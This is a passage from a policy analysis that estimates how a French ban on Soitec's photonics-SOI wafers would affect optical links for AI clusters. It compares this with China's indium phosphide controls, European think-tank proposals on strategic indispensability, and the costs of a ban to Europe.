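A negative result means stocks cover the gap. The formula assumes that replacement supply arrives all at once. If it grows steadily from the first day, the total shortfall, before counting stocks, is about half as large.

| Case | Soitec output still shipping from Singapore | Links that switch | Time to replace | Stocks | Shortfall | Loss if replacement comes all at once | Loss if it grows steadily |
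|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Half | 30% | 12 months | 6 months | 4% | None | None |
| Middle | A third | 20% | 18 months | 3 months | 34% | 3 months | Almost none |
| Severe | A fifth | 10% | 24 months | 3 months | 60% | 11 months | 4 months |
| Singapore stops too | None | 10% | 36 months | 3 months | 84% | 27 months | 12 months |

France could bring about the first three cases on its own. The last would also need Singapore's government to stop shipments, or Soitec's managers to stop them voluntarily, and neither is likely.

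Three months of stock may be an overestimate, because customers as desperate as those Rémont described to Vifflin seldom have much in reserve. Demand is also growing fast, so the same stock will run out sooner. If use doubled, three months of stock would last six weeks, and the loss in the middle case would rise from three months to nearly five.

Probably only a small share of links could switch to modules made without photonics-SOI, because lasers are scarce and these modules typically need eight each instead of two to four. If the supply of indium phosphide were fixed and the laser chips were about the same size, the material saved by giving up one silicon-photonics module would make only a quarter to a half of the lasers needed for its replacement. Takahashi (2026), in a market analyst's overview titled *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics*, found that the laser shortage has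 been pushing manufacturers towards silicon photonics, whereas a ban would require them to move away from it.

### Links, clusters and the companies that buy them

TSMC and the memory makers could keep making accelerators and HBM during a French ban, and existing data centres would need new optical modules only to replace broken ones. New clusters would have slower connections between cabinets.

In an all-optical network with two tiers of switches, two of the four transceivers per accelerator serve the links between tiers. If the operator installs only a third of those links, each accelerator needs about 2.7 transceivers. That saves a third of the transceivers, which is roughly the shortfall in the middle case. Every accelerator is still connected, but when they all exchange data across the network at once, each gets a third of the normal speed.

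If a training run spends a fifth of its time on such exchanges and they take three times as long, each step takes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 times as long, and the cluster does 29 per cent less work in the same time. Programmers could recover part of the loss by arranging the computation so that less data crosses the network. Answering users' questions would slow down less, because many models fit within one cabinet, where copper connects the GPUs.

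By the end of the decade, a cut-off could affect parts closer to the accelerators. Ahmad Abbas and Roy Dagher of the research firm Yole Group expect links inside the cabinet to account for 74 per cent of sales of indium phosphide and gallium arsenide chips for AI optics in 2031, compared with almost nothing today (*A seismic shift in the supply chain*, Compound Semiconductor, 4 December 2026). If optical links replace copper inside the cabinet, a shortage of photonics-SOI could leave finished accelerators idle, unless manufacturers go back to copper designs or use gallium arsenide lasers.

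Takahashi names TSMC, Tower and GlobalFoundries as typical makers of silicon-photonics chips, so a ban would first affect companies based in Taiwan, Israel and the United States. It would then affect the American and Chinese companies that assemble transceivers, many of them in South-East Asia. American cloud companies would probably lose most in the end, because they build the largest clusters. STMicroelectronics, which could keep buying from Bernin, might win customers from the other chipmakers.

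### Indium phosphide, a tighter bottleneck mostly outside Europe

Every silicon-photonics link needs both a photonics-SOI wafer and a laser, so the scarcer of the two limits output. If lasers covered only 80 per cent of demand, losing the first fifth of the photonics-SOI supply would not reduce output further. Because the two shortages overlap, a ban might do less damage than estimated above.

Indium phosphide seems to be the scarcer one now. Wafer makers have the nominal capacity to produce about twice what the market needs, but Abbas and Dagher say this year's usable supply falls short. Some wafers fail inspection, Chinese export approvals are slow, and long-term contracts tie up much of the rest. They expect the industry to take two to three years to catch up. Soitec, by contrast, says it can comfortably cover demand this year and next.

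| | Photonics-SOI wafers | Indium phosphide wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Main makers | Soitec, with 95% by UBS's estimate | Sumitomo Electric and JX in Japan, the American company AXT, which produces in China, and Freiberger in Germany |
| Government with the most control | France, over wafers from Bernin | China, over every shipment from its territory |
| Spare capacity | Probably enough through 2027 | Very little for two to three years |
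| Substitutes | Indium phosphide modules, gallium arsenide lasers and copper, all within limits | Gallium arsenide lasers up to about 100 metres, and copper over a few metres |

Since February 2025, China has required exporters to get approval for every shipment of indium phosphide, which shows that a state can squeeze supply without a ban. The price of a 6-inch indium phosphide wafer rose by about 70 per cent between 2024 and 2026, to roughly $4,000, according to Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*. Growing demand explains part of that rise. China also produces about 70 per cent of the world's indium, by Takahashi's figures, so wafer makers elsewhere can't entirely avoid depending on China.

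Buyers have responded by paying for capacity elsewhere. JX plans to increase its output seven to ten times, and Sumitomo Electric plans to triple its own by fiscal 2028. Europe has a small part in this supply chain. Freiberger makes wafers, the American company Coherent makes indium phosphide devices in Järfälla, Sweden, and the Dutch company SMART Photonics is building a pilot plant in Eindhoven that should be fully running in 2028. None of these companies has a market position like Soitec's.

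Soitec has a much larger market share than any maker of indium phosphide wafers, but China's controls may cause more delay than a French ban would, because the other indium phosphide makers have no spare capacity. Market share overstates leverage when the dominant company can produce outside its government's reach, as Soitec can in Singapore.

### Chemicals and gases

Most of Merck's product families have other sellers, so AI chipmakers could outbid less urgent users. They couldn't do this for a slurry made for one fab, because it has no other buyers. Suppose a fab makes a tenth of the world's accelerators, its only approved slurry comes from Germany, and it holds six months of stock. If approving a replacement took 18 months, the fab would stand idle for 12, and the world would lose 1.2 months of accelerator production. If approval took nine months, the loss would fall to about nine days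 of world production. The loss would be smaller still if Merck could make the slurry at its plants in Taiwan or the United States.

A nitrogen cut-off would do damage faster, but for a shorter time. If the same fab lost its gas for three weeks while the host government took over the gas plant, the world would lose about two days of accelerator production. Scrapping a fifth of the fab's three months' worth of unfinished wafers would add about two more days. A dozen simultaneous shutdowns would be far more serious, but Air Liquide's or Linde's local staff would have to carry out the orders at every site.

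Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium. Under the allocation rule, they would therefore run short only if about three-quarters of the supply were lost, and Europe controls far less than that.

### Proposals to make Europe indispensable

European think tanks have argued since late 2025 about whether the EU should make more of its own chips or strengthen the parts of the supply chain where other countries depend on it. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030. The Commission's research puts the likely share at 11.7 per cent, and ASML estimates that reaching 20 per cent would cost more than €250 billion. *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*, a Centre for Future Generations submission to the Commission, cites both figures as reasons to drop the target.

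The submission recommends that the EU protect the companies that are hard to replace and prepare a list of retaliatory measures in case another country restricts Europe's access to chips. Its examples of existing strengths are ASML, the optics maker Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf and the research centre imec. It treats materials mainly as something to investigate, and proposes that the Commission find out how far the world depends on Europe for etching gases, among other things. It also proposes that companies be made to report who their customers are and how easily those customers could switch. This information could settle whether any fab depends on a single Merck product.

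*Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, argues that being indispensable helps Europe in three ways. Other powers need its cooperation to restrict exports effectively, it can threaten to retaliate, and its customers gain an interest in keeping it stable and supplied. The paper's main example is again ASML. The first and third benefits could apply to photonics-SOI without a French ban. For instance, if Washington wanted to keep the wafers from Chinese companies, it would need France to agree.

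*The Fab is Not Enough* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank GLOBSEC, proposes that by 2035 Europe use its "chokepoints in equipment and materials" to secure access to the most advanced chip production. *The Next Silicon Decade* (2026), also from GLOBSEC, adds optical connections and raw-material processing to the areas where Europe should become indispensable. The 2035 date suggests a plan to build leverage over a decade more than to use what Europe has now.

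All this work is about securing Europe's own access to chips. A country that wants more AI chips can threaten to withhold wafers and hope it never has to, but one that wants to slow AI would have to maintain a ban for years or convince others that it would, so that they accept limits.

The proposals make more sense for lithography machines than for most materials. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, whereas a customer that lost Siltronic could turn to four other large wafer makers. But supporting a promising supplier is useful even if it never becomes a chokepoint, because Europe keeps the factories and the engineers. Institut Montaigne's *Autonomy or Indispensability*, which draws on a consultation with fifty industry leaders, officials and think-tank experts, presents the choice as between rebuilding the whole supply chain at immense cost and controlling a few points in it.

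### What a ban would cost Europe

France could afford to compensate Soitec for lost sales. In November the company forecast more than $300 million of photonics-SOI revenue for the year to March 2027, and it would lose only part of that if shipments from Singapore continued. The lasting damage would come from customers funding rival suppliers. French public investors would bear part of that loss. Soitec's share price almost quadrupled in the first eight months of 2026, largely because of demand for these wafers.

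The deposits are a smaller obstacle than they might seem. If Soitec couldn't deliver, it would presumably have to return the €86 million in deposits it held at the end of September. Supply contracts commonly excuse a company when a government forbids delivery, although the wording of Soitec's contracts is not public. Customers might still sue, particularly if they thought Soitec could have supplied them from Singapore.

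A ban would probably work only once. Suppose that after the first one, customers helped other makers reach 40 per cent of the market, while Singapore still made a third of Soitec's output. A second ban would then leave 60 per cent of normal supply. If AI accounted for four-fifths of demand and a fifth of links could switch, the shortfall would be 5 per cent, and three months of stock would cover it for five years. Slow licensing might preserve the leverage for longer. China's controls on indium phosphide still affect the market after almost two years, partly because demand has grown too fast for new producers to catch up.

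Friendly countries would suffer most. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a study for an Italian institute, describes the European and Taiwanese chip industries as complementary, with Europe leading in equipment and Taiwan in advanced manufacturing. A ban that hurt TSMC would give Taiwan a reason to look for other suppliers just as the EU tries to work more closely with it. The EU's own chip experts are already almost as worried about American leverage as about Chinese leverage, according to a survey by the EU Institute for Security Studies and Institut Montaigne reported in The Next Web's *China and US risks leave Europe’s chip sector facing a bleak future* (2026).

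The United States could also act faster than France. It could stop shipments of AI accelerators to Europe within days, and European data centres have no comparable alternative. By the estimates above, links would start to run short about nine months after a French ban in the middle case and five months after one in the severe case.

A government trying to slow AI might want the ban to hurt American companies, which build most of the largest clusters. But this would make the ban harder to sustain, because it would have to survive American retaliation for most of a year before it caused much delay. If the United States agreed to slow down, it could limit accelerators directly, and a French ban on wafers would add little.
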